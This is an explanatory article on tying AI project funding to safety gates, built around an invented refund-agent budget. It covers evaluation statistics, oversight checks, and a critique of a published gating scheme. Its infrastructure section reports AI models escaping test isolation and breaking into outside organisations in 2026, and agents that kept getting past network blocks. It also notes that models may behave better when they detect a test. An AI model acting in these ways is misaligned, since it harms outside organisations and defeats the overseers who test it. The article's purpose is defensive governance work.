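# Staged funding tied to safety gates for AI projects

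## What staged funding with safety gates means

Staged funding is a way of paying for a project whose outcome is hard to predict. The funder splits the budget into parts and decides before paying each part whether the work so far justifies it. Product companies, venture capital firms and government research agencies have used it for decades, mostly to avoid spending a lot on projects that turn out not to work or not to sell. Funders of artificial intelligence projects can also use it for safety, by making the next payment depend on evidence that the system is safe enough for what it will do next, especially if it will do more of its work without a person checking.

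The issue is most acute with AI agents. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* defines an agent as a system that plans, decides and acts independently toward a goal, within limits that humans set. The same software can require approval for every step or for none, so somebody has to decide when to loosen the limits and on what evidence.

### The basic terms

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds, one of the examples in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI also advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human. At first the retailer's agent only reads complaints and drafts decisions, and a clerk approves or corrects each one. Later it issues refunds of up to $50 by itself. These are two autonomy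 levels, which define how much a system may do without a person approving each action.

The months of drafting form a stage, a period of work with its own budget that ends at a gate, where the retailer's managers decide whether to fund the next stage. Suppose the retailer has promised an outside developer $500,000 and pays $200,000 of it for the drafting stage. The remaining $300,000 is a tranche, a part of a promised sum that the developer receives only after meeting the conditions. The managers' choice at the gate is called the go/no-go decision, although they can also put the project on hold or send it back for rework.

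A milestone is a broader term than a safety gate and covers any event or result that triggers a payment, such as the ten-thousandth draft, a signed customer or a successful security test. Many milestones provide no information about safety, so a payment schedule full of them can look like a series of safety gates without containing one.

### The six parts of a gate

In full, the retailer's gate might require the developer to submit a record of 5,000 drafts, each paired with the clerk's own decision, and the result of a test of the off switch. To pass, no more than 25 of the drafts may have proposed a refund that the clerk refused, and the switch must stop all payments within a minute. The head of finance, not the head of the refund project, decides on 30 June. If no decision is made that day, the project fails the gate. A pass releases the $300,000 and allows the agent to issue refunds of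 up to $50. After a fail, the agent goes on drafting and the developer gets no new money until it has fixed the faults. The head of finance may waive a condition in writing, with a reason and an expiry date, but nobody may waive the test of the switch.

The six parts of a safety gate are evidence, a threshold, a decider, a consequence, a deadline and a waiver rule. A gate missing any of these can still look complete on an organisation chart.

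Evidence and threshold are separate parts of a gate, though people tend to confuse them. In an example from KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a short guide for managers of innovation projects, the evidence is a forecast of market growth that the team must deliver, and the threshold is growth of at least 6% a year. If a gate has no specified evidence, the managers end up judging how confident the team sounds. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) describes product teams that put their effort into slide decks and rehearsed presentations, often at the expense of technical progress. If there is evidence but no threshold, the managers see the result before they decide what counts as passing. Suppose 60 of the 5,000 drafts were wrong, more than twice the limit. If that limit had not been written down beforehand, someone at the meeting would argue that 98.8% correct was good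 enough.

Robert Cooper, the management scholar behind the best-known gated process, writes in *Stage-Gate®* (2026) that the gatekeepers, who decide at each gate, should be the senior managers who control the people and money the team needs next. Where nobody holds that role, the project team in effect approves itself, or a committee makes recommendations that no one is responsible for acting on. Cooper's rule doesn't require the gatekeepers to be independent of the project, but a safety gate probably needs that too.

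A gate differs from a status meeting because it has consequences for the project. Cooper wants each gate to end in Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle (his word for rework). He also wants a Go to come with a budget and staff, because managers sometimes approve projects without giving them resources. Elsewhere he recommends "Gates with Teeth" for companies whose pipelines have filled up with under-resourced projects.

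Without a deadline for the next gate, a sound project can be left waiting while its staff leave, and an unready one can keep spending its current budget until someone calls the meeting. In Cooper's process, the gatekeepers set the date of the next gate whenever they make a Go decision. NASA reviews its space projects at Key Decision Points, where the decision-maker can approve a project with "liens", which are conditions it must clear within an agreed time. Without that time limit, the project could continue without ever meeting the conditions.

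Designers most easily forget the waiver rule, which Cooper's 2026 definition also lacks. A waiver is a decision to pay or proceed although the project has missed a condition. Without a rule, people under pressure will probably still make exceptions and leave no record of them. NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) contains an early waiver rule, which told officials to request only exceptions that were "clearly necessary and justified". The wording leaves plenty of room for argument, but it requires whoever wants an exception to justify it.

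### What a funder can hold back

Funders usually enforce gates by withholding money, which is a slow way to influence a project. A team with savings or a second backer can carry on without the tranche, and a funder can rarely recover money already paid. Withholding computing power, the processor time on which developers train and run models, has a more direct effect. Developers who need thousands of chips for a training run cannot start without them, however much money they have. For the refund agent, though, withholding computing power would have almost no effect, because reading complaints takes so little of it.

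Withholding permission to act is easy and directly limits harm. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system cannot issue a bad refund. But a developer who lacks permission to deploy can still keep building a more capable system as long as the money and chips keep coming. The safety frameworks of the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, work mainly by controlling permission.

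The levers available depend on who is paying. A company's own board can use all three and can demand to see the test results, but the company also profits if the project passes. An outside investor relies on a contract, which in venture capital is the stock-purchase agreement. *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman, 1990) explains that this agreement covers the amount and timing of the investment, information rights and the structure of the board. The investor can therefore delay money and ask difficult questions, but would not ordinarily decide what the software may do from day to day. A public agency or a charity can write safety conditions into a grant and does not profit if the project passes, but it has influence only while the recipient needs its money.

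### Paying for capability and paying for evidence of safety

"Funding as autonomy increases" can describe two quite different contracts. Under a capability contract, the retailer pays the $300,000 once the agent handles 80% of refund requests without a clerk. Under a safety contract, it pays the same sum once the agent, still only drafting, has met the error limit and the off switch has worked. The agent gets its new permission only at that point.

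The two contracts differ in the order of events and in the developer's incentives. Under the capability contract, the agent gets autonomy before the developer gets paid. Every case the agent hands to a clerk counts against the developer, so the developer gains by making it hand over fewer doubtful cases. A serious fault found the week before payment hurts the developer. Under the safety contract, the developer earns nothing by giving the agent autonomy early, and a fault found in time won't make the project fail the gate.

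In practice, both contracts pay for some of the same engineering work, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes also needs less help. The safety contract also gives the developer a reason to seek an easy test, such as one with 5,000 simple complaints about late parcels and none from a practised fraudster. Cooper and Zhao's complaint that teams come to treat "getting through the gate" as winning applies to safety tests as much as to sales forecasts. The developer has less reason to hunt for faults that the funder's test is unlikely to catch.

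A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, while a safeguard evaluation tests whether the measures meant to prevent harm work. A good result on a capability evaluation is, if anything, a reason to ask for more from the safeguard evaluation, and it would be a mistake to treat it as partial evidence of safety.

A company can also run a careful gated process for AI without settling whether the AI is safe. Cooper, writing for Stage-Gate International, the consultancy he co-founded, describes four stages for bringing AI tools into a business: a business case, alpha testing, pilots with users, and production. The business case includes risks, but the tests that follow concern technical feasibility, user adoption and business impact. Companies "embed governance" only in the last stage, when they are already rolling the tool out to everyone.

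### Where the method comes from

The method has that emphasis because it developed around cost and commercial promise. Cooper developed Stage-Gate by studying how successful product teams in leading companies took projects from idea to launch. The name first appeared in print in 1988, and *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the process to managers as a new tool. Its current full version has five stages (concept, business case, development, testing, launch), with a gate before each. Cooper compares it to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as the cards turn up, because the company commits larger sums only as its information improves.

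Cooper cites a 2010 benchmarking study in which 88% of American firms that develop new products used some form of the process, and a later global survey in which about 54% of firms used Stage-Gate or something similar. This popularity is weak evidence that gating selects good projects. Cooper and Zhao report that only 30% of the projects that companies approve for development succeed in the market, and call this worse than a coin toss. The comparison is a bit unfair because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have done. If one in twenty of them would have succeeded, 30% is a good record.

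Government had divided projects into phases earlier. Cooper distinguishes his gates from the phase reviews that NASA developed in the 1960s, which he says checked whether a project was ready but not whether it was still worth having. NASA's 1968 guidelines suggest that the phases were meant to do more, since their stated purpose was to give managers an adequate basis for deciding on commitments. In practice, the reviews may have been closer to Cooper's description. Staff at NASA's Goddard centre, summarising a later rulebook in NASA's *7120.5D*, wrote that the agency introduced Key Decision Points to "force a conscious decision" by managers, after criticism from federal auditors and other reviewers.

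The clearest public case of staged funding is the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), under which American federal agencies fund research in small companies. SBIR and its sister programme for technology transfer have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 businesses since 1982, according to University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). The US Small Business Administration's *Policy Directives* prescribe three phases. Phase I tests whether an idea is feasible, Phase II develops it, and Phase III takes it to commercial or government use. Under the earlier version of the rules that *The SBIR Program* describes, a Phase I award was normally no more than $150,000 for six months, and Phase II funding depended on the Phase I results.

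In 1992 Congress told the agencies running SBIR to weigh commercial potential as well as scientific merit and, for Phase II, to consider whether private funding was available, as the National Academies recount. This changed what the phases rewarded without changing the phases themselves, so a funder could in principle add safety evidence as a criterion in the same way. But Phase III funding comes from outside the programme, so the agency has no SBIR money left to withhold just when the product comes into wide use. Public money can also stop for reasons unrelated to any gate. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) records a gap in legal authority that ended only in April 2026.

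Venture capitalists developed staged funding independently. They pay young companies in rounds and can stop funding them between rounds. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, found that venture capitalists monitor companies more often in industries that spend heavily on research.

### What AI agents do to the process

Cooper now thinks AI will shrink the process he designed. He reasons that a company pays for a stage mainly to learn something before investing more. Cooper (2024) had already taken up the economists' description of AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, and *Stage-Gate Agentic* (Cooper, 2025) extends the argument to agents. If agents can do the market analysis, feasibility study and financial model in hours or days instead of weeks, calling the gatekeepers together may cost more than letting the agent carry out the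 next step. One manager he quotes compared such a meeting to "convening an executive meeting to approve a Google search".

Cooper therefore cuts the five stages to three: business case, development with validation, and launch. Humans still make the decision at each gate, while AI systems score projects and search for missing data. In the longer term, he expects "dynamic gating", in which software continuously reassesses a project and formal meetings become rarer. Most of this is a forecast. He expects fully working versions of the development stage to be five to ten years away for engineered products, and he concedes that his best corporate examples, such as a 22% cut in development time at Procter & Gamble, involve AI tools rather than agents.

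By August 2026 Cooper had gone further, proposing with Zhao that gatekeepers ask whether there is a good reason not to move ahead and, if they find none, give a "Conditional Go", with tests to follow while the project continues. They acknowledge a tradeoff between two kinds of error. Early Stage-Gate leaned toward avoiding false positives (bad projects that get through), but in fast-moving industries false negatives (good projects that managers kill) are the greater danger. They also warn of a "perpetual-go machine" that nobody ever halts, and to prevent it they propose a dashboard that lets managers call a review whenever the numbers turn bad. The dashboard they suggest shows punctuality, economic value, likelihood of success, return per dollar and a go/kill recommendation, but it has no measure of safety.

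The proposal is reasonable for new products, since a company whose product fails loses its own money and learns something. It may even suit the refund agent, where each mistake costs at most $50 and the retailer can switch the agent off. It suits a safety gate much less well when the harm falls on outsiders or cannot be undone. In those cases a false pass (an unsafe project that gets through) does far more damage than a false stop (a sound project that the gatekeepers halt), and "no good reason not to" may only mean that nobody has looked. Agents also won't speed up the collection of every kind of evidence. They can invent ten thousand test complaints overnight, but finding out how the refund agent copes with real customers still requires waiting for those customers to complain.

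## How a budget is tied to autonomy, evaluations and infrastructure

Suppose the retailer now wants its refund agent to handle nearly all refunds, about 100,000 a month. It sets aside $10 million for the project, split into four tranches, one for each stage. In the first stage ($0.5 million), the agent only drafts decisions. In the second ($1.5 million), it pays refunds after a clerk approves each one. In the third ($3 million), it pays small refunds alone and clerks review them afterwards. In the fourth ($5 million), it works alone and flags exceptions. The retailer keeps half the money until the last gate. The sums are made up, but the reasoning that links them to permissions and tests applies to projects of other sizes.

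### Choosing the autonomy levels

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. For agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is a convenient starting point. It ranks agents by the role left to the user, who is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

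Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. For a funder, this means a better model doesn't by itself move the project up a level.

The retailer's first two stages are both near the operator end of this scale, because even a level 1 agent may propose actions and carry them out once the user agrees. The stages differ in agency, Feng and colleagues' term for an agent's capacity to act on an intention. Agency depends heavily on the agent's tools, and in the second stage the agent gets a connection to the payment system. The third and fourth stages both resemble level 4, where the agent turns to a human only when it is stuck or an action is consequential. The retailer skips levels 2 and 3, since planning a refund jointly with a clerk would take longer than doing it by hand, and it never pays for level 5.

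A gate therefore needs to state both how much the agent does without approval and what it can reach. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) rates these on separate five-level scales and adds that whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend on who authorised it. For example, a payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover if a clerk approved it.

The contract should also name the scale it uses, because a payment due "at level 3" could mean two different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an older scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which the roles describe the AI rather than the user. In that scale "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3, the reverse of Feng's order.

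Assigning autonomy levels to kinds of action is safer than assigning one level to the whole agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record of approvals, changes and outcomes for each class of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that separates actions in this way. Its agents read data and edit files in the user's own directories without asking, but a human approves every job they submit. The developers want evidence of reliable unaided work before they relax that requirement. The refund agent could likewise answer "where is my parcel?" without approval long before it handles money.

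### The budget, gate by gate

In the table below, a serious failure means a refund to someone who had no right to it, or any exposure of a customer's data.

| Gate | A pass releases | Evaluations | Infrastructure checks | Decider | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million; drafting only | Replay of 200 old complaints, to see whether the drafts are usable | Test environment has no route to payments or the internet; logs capture every draft | Head of finance, on a signed report from the security team | The project does not start |
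| 2 | $1.5 million; payment after a clerk's approval | 5,000 drafts with at most 25 wrong; attempted fraud by outside testers | Payment system refuses any refund without a clerk's approval; off switch works within a minute | Head of finance | Drafting continues on the money left; no new tranche |
| 3 | $3 million; refunds up to $50 alone, at most 10,000 a month, with later review | 3,000 independent runs without a serious failure; clerks catch bad proposals planted among good ones | Payment system enforces both limits; alarms reach a person on duty | Heads of finance and security, who must both agree | Clerks go on approving every refund |
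| 4 | $5 million; refunds up to $200 alone, up to 100,000 a month, exceptions flagged | 30,000 refunds without a serious failure; tests of what the agent flags and what it misses | Shutdown drill at full load; outside security test | Risk committee of the board | Limits stay at $50 and 10,000 a month |

Gate 3 includes planted proposals because approval can become a habit. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, and a record of 10,000 approved refunds is weak evidence if the clerks had stopped reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests treating it as a warning sign when clerks approve more and more proposals unchanged while the company has to reverse more and more of the results. In that case, the agent should not move up.

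For gate 4, *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers two measures that suit the flagging of exceptions. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carried out without escalating them to a human. Escalation precision is the share of escalations where the human changed the outcome or confirmed that the case needed approval. The retailer needs both measures because an agent could reduce its false-autonomy rate to zero by escalating everything.

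### How many clean runs a gate needs

The figure of 3,000 runs at gate 3 assumes that runs are independent and that the agent fails seriously with the same probability *p* on each one. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 clean runs.

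Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this bound and gives 299 clean trials as the matching figure for a rate of 1 in 100.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the agent acts. That bound allows up to ten serious failures a month at 10,000 refunds, and up to 100 at 100,000 refunds. If the retailer can accept only ten a month at the higher volume, the threshold at gate 4 has to be 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 refunds without a serious failure to establish. With the 1 in 1,000 threshold, the true number of failures may well be zero, but the retailer would be paying $5 million without being able to rule out 100 a month.

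Gathering evidence also costs money. If an experienced clerk needs 20 minutes to check a run properly, at a cost of $20, then checking 3,000 runs costs $60,000 and checking 30,000 costs $600,000. Showing that serious failures happen at most once a month at full volume would take 300,000 clean runs and $6 million, more than the largest tranche. Some thresholds are therefore too expensive to verify by counting failures. If even one leak of card details a month would be intolerable, the retailer does better to keep card details away from the agent than to test how often it leaks them.

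Requiring a perfect record also stops sound projects. An agent that fails once in 3,000 runs fails a third as often as gate 3 allows, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures would pass more of these agents. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify software that learned by trial and error, calculates the test lengths for a looser standard, a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence: 45 runs if no failures are allowed, 77 if one is allowed and 105 if two are. By the same method, the retailer could accept two serious failures in about 6,300 runs and still claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The longer test would cost an extra $66,000 and raise the good agent's chance of passing to about 65%.

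The retailer has to choose the length of the test beforehand. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the developer may start over after each bad result and report only the best, ten attempts raise that chance to 40%. A failure should therefore stay in the count unless the developer fixes the fault, in which case the count restarts at zero because the system has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies the same reasoning to track records, which need to be reassessed after a change to the model version, prompts or surrounding software.

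All of this assumes that each run is a separate trial and resembles the work to come. If a tester makes 3,000 complaints by rewording 30, and the rewording makes no difference to the agent, the real sample is 30 and the bound is close to 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that frontier developers report results in units that do not convert into independent trials, such as repeated attempts at one task, or tasks with up to 30 attempts each. It adds that a 0% reported without a denominator might not mean zero failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that such certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. Those assumptions would also fail if a model behaved better when it detected a test.

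Better tests can reduce the number needed. Kaur compares a fixed list of prompts with a skilled attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000, one failed attack of this kind is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts. The attack's success rates are illustrative, and a real tester would first have to measure them on systems already known to be safe or unsafe. Still, the retailer would probably learn more from a week of testing by a practised fraudster than from another 3,000 easy complaints.

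### Funding the next gate before reaching it

Each tranche has to pay for the evidence needed at the next gate, because a project couldn't run a gate's tests if the money for them arrived only after it passed. In the retailer's budget, $150,000 of the first tranche pays for the tests at gate 2, $400,000 of the second for those at gate 3, and $1 million of the third for those at gate 4. The retailer also reserves $500,000 of the last tranche for incidents, which brings testing and recovery to about a fifth of the $10 million. It has to pay for the evidence for gate 1 from its own funds, before the project formally exists.

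Developers who run short of money will tend to cut testing first, because less testing does not make the product look worse. The retailer can prevent this by setting aside money that can be spent only on testing and paying outside testers directly, whatever they find.

Safeguards also need to be in place before the agent gains autonomy. If the $3 million tranche paid for monitoring and also came with permission to act alone, the agent would issue refunds unmonitored until the engineers had finished the monitoring. The second tranche therefore pays for building it, and the agent becomes eligible to act alone only after gate 3 confirms that it works. The retailer can then grant permission in steps, starting with 500 refunds a month.

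The lead time is much longer for laboratories whose agents do AI research. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported the conclusions of a 20-person workshop on what developers should have in place by the time agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a tranche released when agents reach that threshold would come two years too late. They describe their thresholds as tools for communication, not triggers for action, so a funder who wanted to use them as gates would have to add the measurements.

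### Conditions that cannot offset one another

Many companies score projects by adding up points, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose the retailer gave accuracy half the weight, customer satisfaction 30% and the off switch 20%. An agent with 99 points for accuracy, 98 for satisfaction and none for the switch would score 79 out of 100, and a manager with a pass mark of 75 would release the money. But the retailer needs the off switch for when the agent stops being accurate, so a high accuracy score can't make up for not having one. The retailer should require a pass on each safety condition separately and use points only to compare projects that have passed them all.

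This makes false stops more common. If a gate has ten separate conditions and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound project, the gate will stop about 40% of sound projects. The retailer should keep the list of absolute conditions short, and let the developer repair and repeat a faulty check without going through the whole gate again.

### The infrastructure checks

Isolation comes first because the agent may do harm during testing. In July 2026, several models with strong hacking skills got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during OpenAI's internal evaluations. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July.

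Other developers then reported incidents of their own. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model got onto the internet during a test by Irregular, a security start-up, and hacked another company. In August, Meta blamed the incident on a misconfiguration. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

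TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security vendor Forescout, distinguishes two causes. Some models exploited weaknesses in their isolation, while others used a route someone had left open by mistake. The models in the second group had been told they were inside a simulation. Forescout has an interest in concluding that companies need better network security, but the facts support that conclusion. The testers believed they had isolated the models, and the models' instructions reflected that belief, though nobody had confirmed it.

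Another incident followed even though these cases were already known. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that in October agents under test at Trajectory Labs reached the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and kept getting past network blocks until the company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this. The testers had set an impossible task and told the agents never to give up, so the episode is a poor guide to ordinary use. It is still a fair test of the test environment's isolation, which has to hold against a persistent agent.

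Runs without incidents are weak evidence that a system is isolated. If each of the three incidents in 141,000 runs was a single run, a sample of 3,000 would have had only about a 6% chance of including one, and Anthropic's staff might have concluded that there was no problem. The retailer should check the isolation directly. Someone who did not build the test environment should compare its actual settings with the intended ones, which catches routes left open by mistake. A skilled tester should then try to break out of the environment, which catches weak barriers. Both checks need repeating after every change to the environment.

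Access limits restrict what the agent can do with the connections it has. The payment system, not the agent's instructions, should enforce the $50 maximum. It should also send refunds only to the card that paid for the purchase, so that a fraudster who persuades the agent still can't redirect the money to another card. A tester can easily check the maximum by using the agent's credentials to request a $51 refund and confirming that the payment system refuses it.

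Anthropic could review 141,000 past runs only because it had records of them, and the refund agent's logs must support a similar search. They should include the proposals that clerks rejected or the agent abandoned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a log of only completed actions has survivorship bias, since the worst ideas tend to be the ones someone stopped. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, and the checker should try to reconstruct a few randomly chosen refunds from the records alone.

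Monitoring needs a separate check because even a perfect log doesn't help if nobody reads it in time. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended. At 100,000 refunds a month, the refund agent would issue about 20,000 in six days. Before gate 3, the retailer can run an unannounced emergency drill and time how long the staff on duty take to respond. Clymer and colleagues ask frontier laboratories for similar monitoring of computing power, with tools that reveal when an agent starts an unauthorised training run.

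A shutdown test with one copy of the agent running under light load doesn't prove much. At full load, the switch may have to stop hundreds of copies, along with queued payments and jobs scheduled for the night. The person on duty must also have the authority to use the switch without first contacting a director.

The last check, security, covers theft and tampering by outsiders, employees and the agent itself. For the retailer, this mostly means having outside specialists try to steal the agent's credentials or alter its logs. Frontier laboratories need far stronger security. Clymer and colleagues recommend that, by the time AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, laboratories should be able to stop both well-resourced attackers and the AI systems from copying the software. They expect this to take years.

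### Taking back permission and money

Permission should be easier to lose than to gain. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a design in which agents earn autonomy skill by skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. Under this design, the refund agent would go back to asking for approval as soon as monitoring detected a serious failure, and the managers could discuss the cause afterwards. An unnecessary demotion would take up some of the clerks' time, but a late one could let through thousands of bad refunds.

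An agent should regain autonomy more slowly than it loses it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a cooling-off period so that an agent near the threshold doesn't bounce between levels. It rules out expired or contradicted evidence, so the retailer could not readmit the agent based on the 3,000 clean runs from before the incident. The paper also treats a change as a promotion if it allows a consequential request that the old limits would have blocked. Raising the limit from $50 to $60 or adding a tool would count. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for autonomy certificates, which outside bodies would issue. A change in the agent's tools or surroundings would void the certificate until the developer renewed it.

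Money is harder to take back, so the retailer should avoid paying it all at once. It can split the last $5 million into nine monthly instalments of $500,000 and an incident reserve of $500,000. After a serious failure, it freezes the instalments and opens the reserve to pay for finding the cause, compensating customers and repeating the tests. Freezing everything would leave the developer without funds to repair a system that may still be handling customers' money.

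Developers may hide incidents if reporting them stops their income. To reduce this risk, the retailer can demote the agent after every serious failure but base payment on whether the developer reported it. A developer that reports a failure within a day still receives the full amount, but later. If the retailer discovers a failure the developer hid, it ends the contract.

### A published scheme: the Moral Check

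A more formal version of such a system comes from Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, a September preprint that combines a review of 130 studies with a design for four gates. The first gate is a yes/no decision before a project gets any computing power. An oversight board has to approve a written statement of the system's purpose, its prohibited uses and the trade-offs its developers accept. The second gate examines training and the third tests the model against attacks. At the fourth, the company calculates a Moral Check Index:

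MCI = *G* × (0.35 × foresight + 0.35 × justification + 0.30 × auditing)

Each of the three scores runs from 0 to 100. *G* is 1 if the model has breached no critical safety limit and 0 otherwise. Release requires an index of at least 80 and *G* = 1. In the worked example, scores of 82, 88 and 79 give an index of 83.2, which passes, but one critical breach would reduce the index to zero.

Amin and colleagues include the multiplier *G* so that good paperwork can't make up for a dangerous fault, which is also the argument for the retailer's off switch. They place the first gate before training because a company that has already spent the money will find reasons to justify the result. This reasoning is plausible, and the early gate makes the scheme stricter about timing than most. But the first gate requires a document and no test result, so a developer with a well-written statement of purpose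 could pass it without any working safeguards. The refund agent's first $500,000, by contrast, depends on a check of the test environment.

Amin and colleagues give no derivation for the pass mark of 80, the minimum of 75 on individual scores or the weights, and they concede that each sector must choose its own weights. Their review found that the literature lacked quantitative go/no-go thresholds, so they probably had nothing to derive the numbers from. The numbers are also inconsistent. The minimum for justification is 80 in one table and 75 elsewhere, so a project with 78 points for justification would pass or fail depending on which minimum the auditor applied. The permitted drift in the system's behaviour is 2.0% in one place and 2.5% in another.

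Some of the thresholds are also easier to meet than they look. The scheme requires hazard forecasts with a Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0) of 0.25 or less. Someone who answers "50%" to every question scores exactly 0.25 and passes. The third gate allows up to 5% of attacks to succeed but sets no minimum number of attempts. A system could therefore pass after ten failed attacks, although the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be about 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 attacks, all of them failed. The automatic veto must act within 50 milliseconds, which makes sense for stopping a live payment but not for a release decision that follows weeks of tests.

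The index also lets high scores offset low ones wherever *G* does not apply. The minimum scores of 75 for foresight and justification, combined with a perfect 100 for auditing, give an index of 82.5, which is a pass.

Amin and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason for their scheme, but they attribute it mainly to exposed credentials and unverified model files. They propose requiring a signed digital token before any model can go into service. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still undergoing the kind of adversarial testing that the scheme places at its third gate, so a token required for release would not have stopped them.

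## The case for paying only after safety has been shown

When an AI project begins, the developer can't yet say whether the system will be safe to run with less supervision, and the funder knows even less. People who want to tie funding to safety evidence argue that paying in tranches lets the funder wait for that evidence instead of committing the whole budget on a first impression. The funder can then withhold the remaining money if the evidence is bad.

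### What it is worth to look first

Suppose a project costs £100 million and has a 30% chance of proving sound. It returns £250 million if it is sound and nothing otherwise. The expected value of committing the full sum is 0.3 × £250 million − £100 million = −£25 million, so a sensible funder would turn the project down.

Now suppose the first £10 million pays for a test that shows for certain whether the project is sound, and the funder pays the other £90 million only if it is. The project is then worth £38 million (0.3 × (250 − 90) − 10), which makes it worth funding even though its odds of success have not changed. The value rises by £63 million because the funder saves £90 million in the 70% of cases where the project fails. Economists call this gain option value, because the funder has bought the right to continue without the obligation to do so.

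If the test costs £*c* million of the £100 million budget, the staged project is worth £(45 − 0.7*c*) million, which stays positive until *c* reaches about 64. A funder could therefore spend well over half the budget on the test and still do better than by refusing the project. The fifth of its budget that the retailer set aside for testing and recovery looks modest by comparison.

The gain shrinks as the funder becomes more confident. If the chance of soundness is 90%, the same £10 million test adds only £9 million, a tenth of the £90 million at stake. Funders who are already sure that a project is safe will therefore see little reason to pay for a gate, even if they are wrong.

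These calculations make staging look better than it is, because they leave out errors in the test, the downsides of waiting, and any harm the test itself causes. No real evaluation is guaranteed to be right, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a test at the time.

### Leverage and the burden of proof

A funder benefits from information only if it can still act on it. The refund project's four tranches leave the retailer holding 95% of its $10 million after gate 1, 80% after gate 2 and 50% after gate 3. With four equal tranches, it would hold 75%, 50% and 25%. Making the later payments larger slows the funder's loss of leverage but can't prevent it. The funder's power over the developer still declines as the agent moves from only drafting to paying out money alone, which is a good reason to split the last tranche into monthly instalments.

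Paying in tranches also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If the retailer had paid everything at the start, a manager who grew worried about the agent would have to call a meeting, win over colleagues and perhaps break a contract, while the developer argued against her. Under the gated budget, the developer has to provide evidence of safety, and the project fails the gate if nobody decides by 30 June. The manager only has to withhold her signature. This probably matters most when the evidence is unclear, because that is when it is easiest to argue for carrying on.

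A strict version of the rule, in which developers earn nothing until they have proved their system safe, would mostly favour large companies, because developers would have to pay their engineers while they gather the proof. In the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, ministers offer some payments upfront because smaller firms lack the cash reserves of larger ones. The retailer's budget avoids the problem because each tranche covers the tests for the next gate. Before each payment, the developer must show that the next step is safe enough to take, not that the finished product is safe.

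### Evidence from venture capital

Most of the research on staged funding concerns venture capital. Gompers studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors made new funding decisions more often in research-heavy industries and in companies with few physical assets or much of their value in future growth. Stopping late is expensive in those companies because there is little left to sell. Companies that eventually went public had also received more money, in more rounds, than those that failed, as one would expect if investors were using what they learned.

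The study is observational, and the investors chose the schedules themselves, so it is good evidence about where experienced investors think close monitoring is worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence that the monitoring improved the companies. An AI laboratory has most of the features that Gompers associates with short funding rounds, although its chips and data centres are physical assets.

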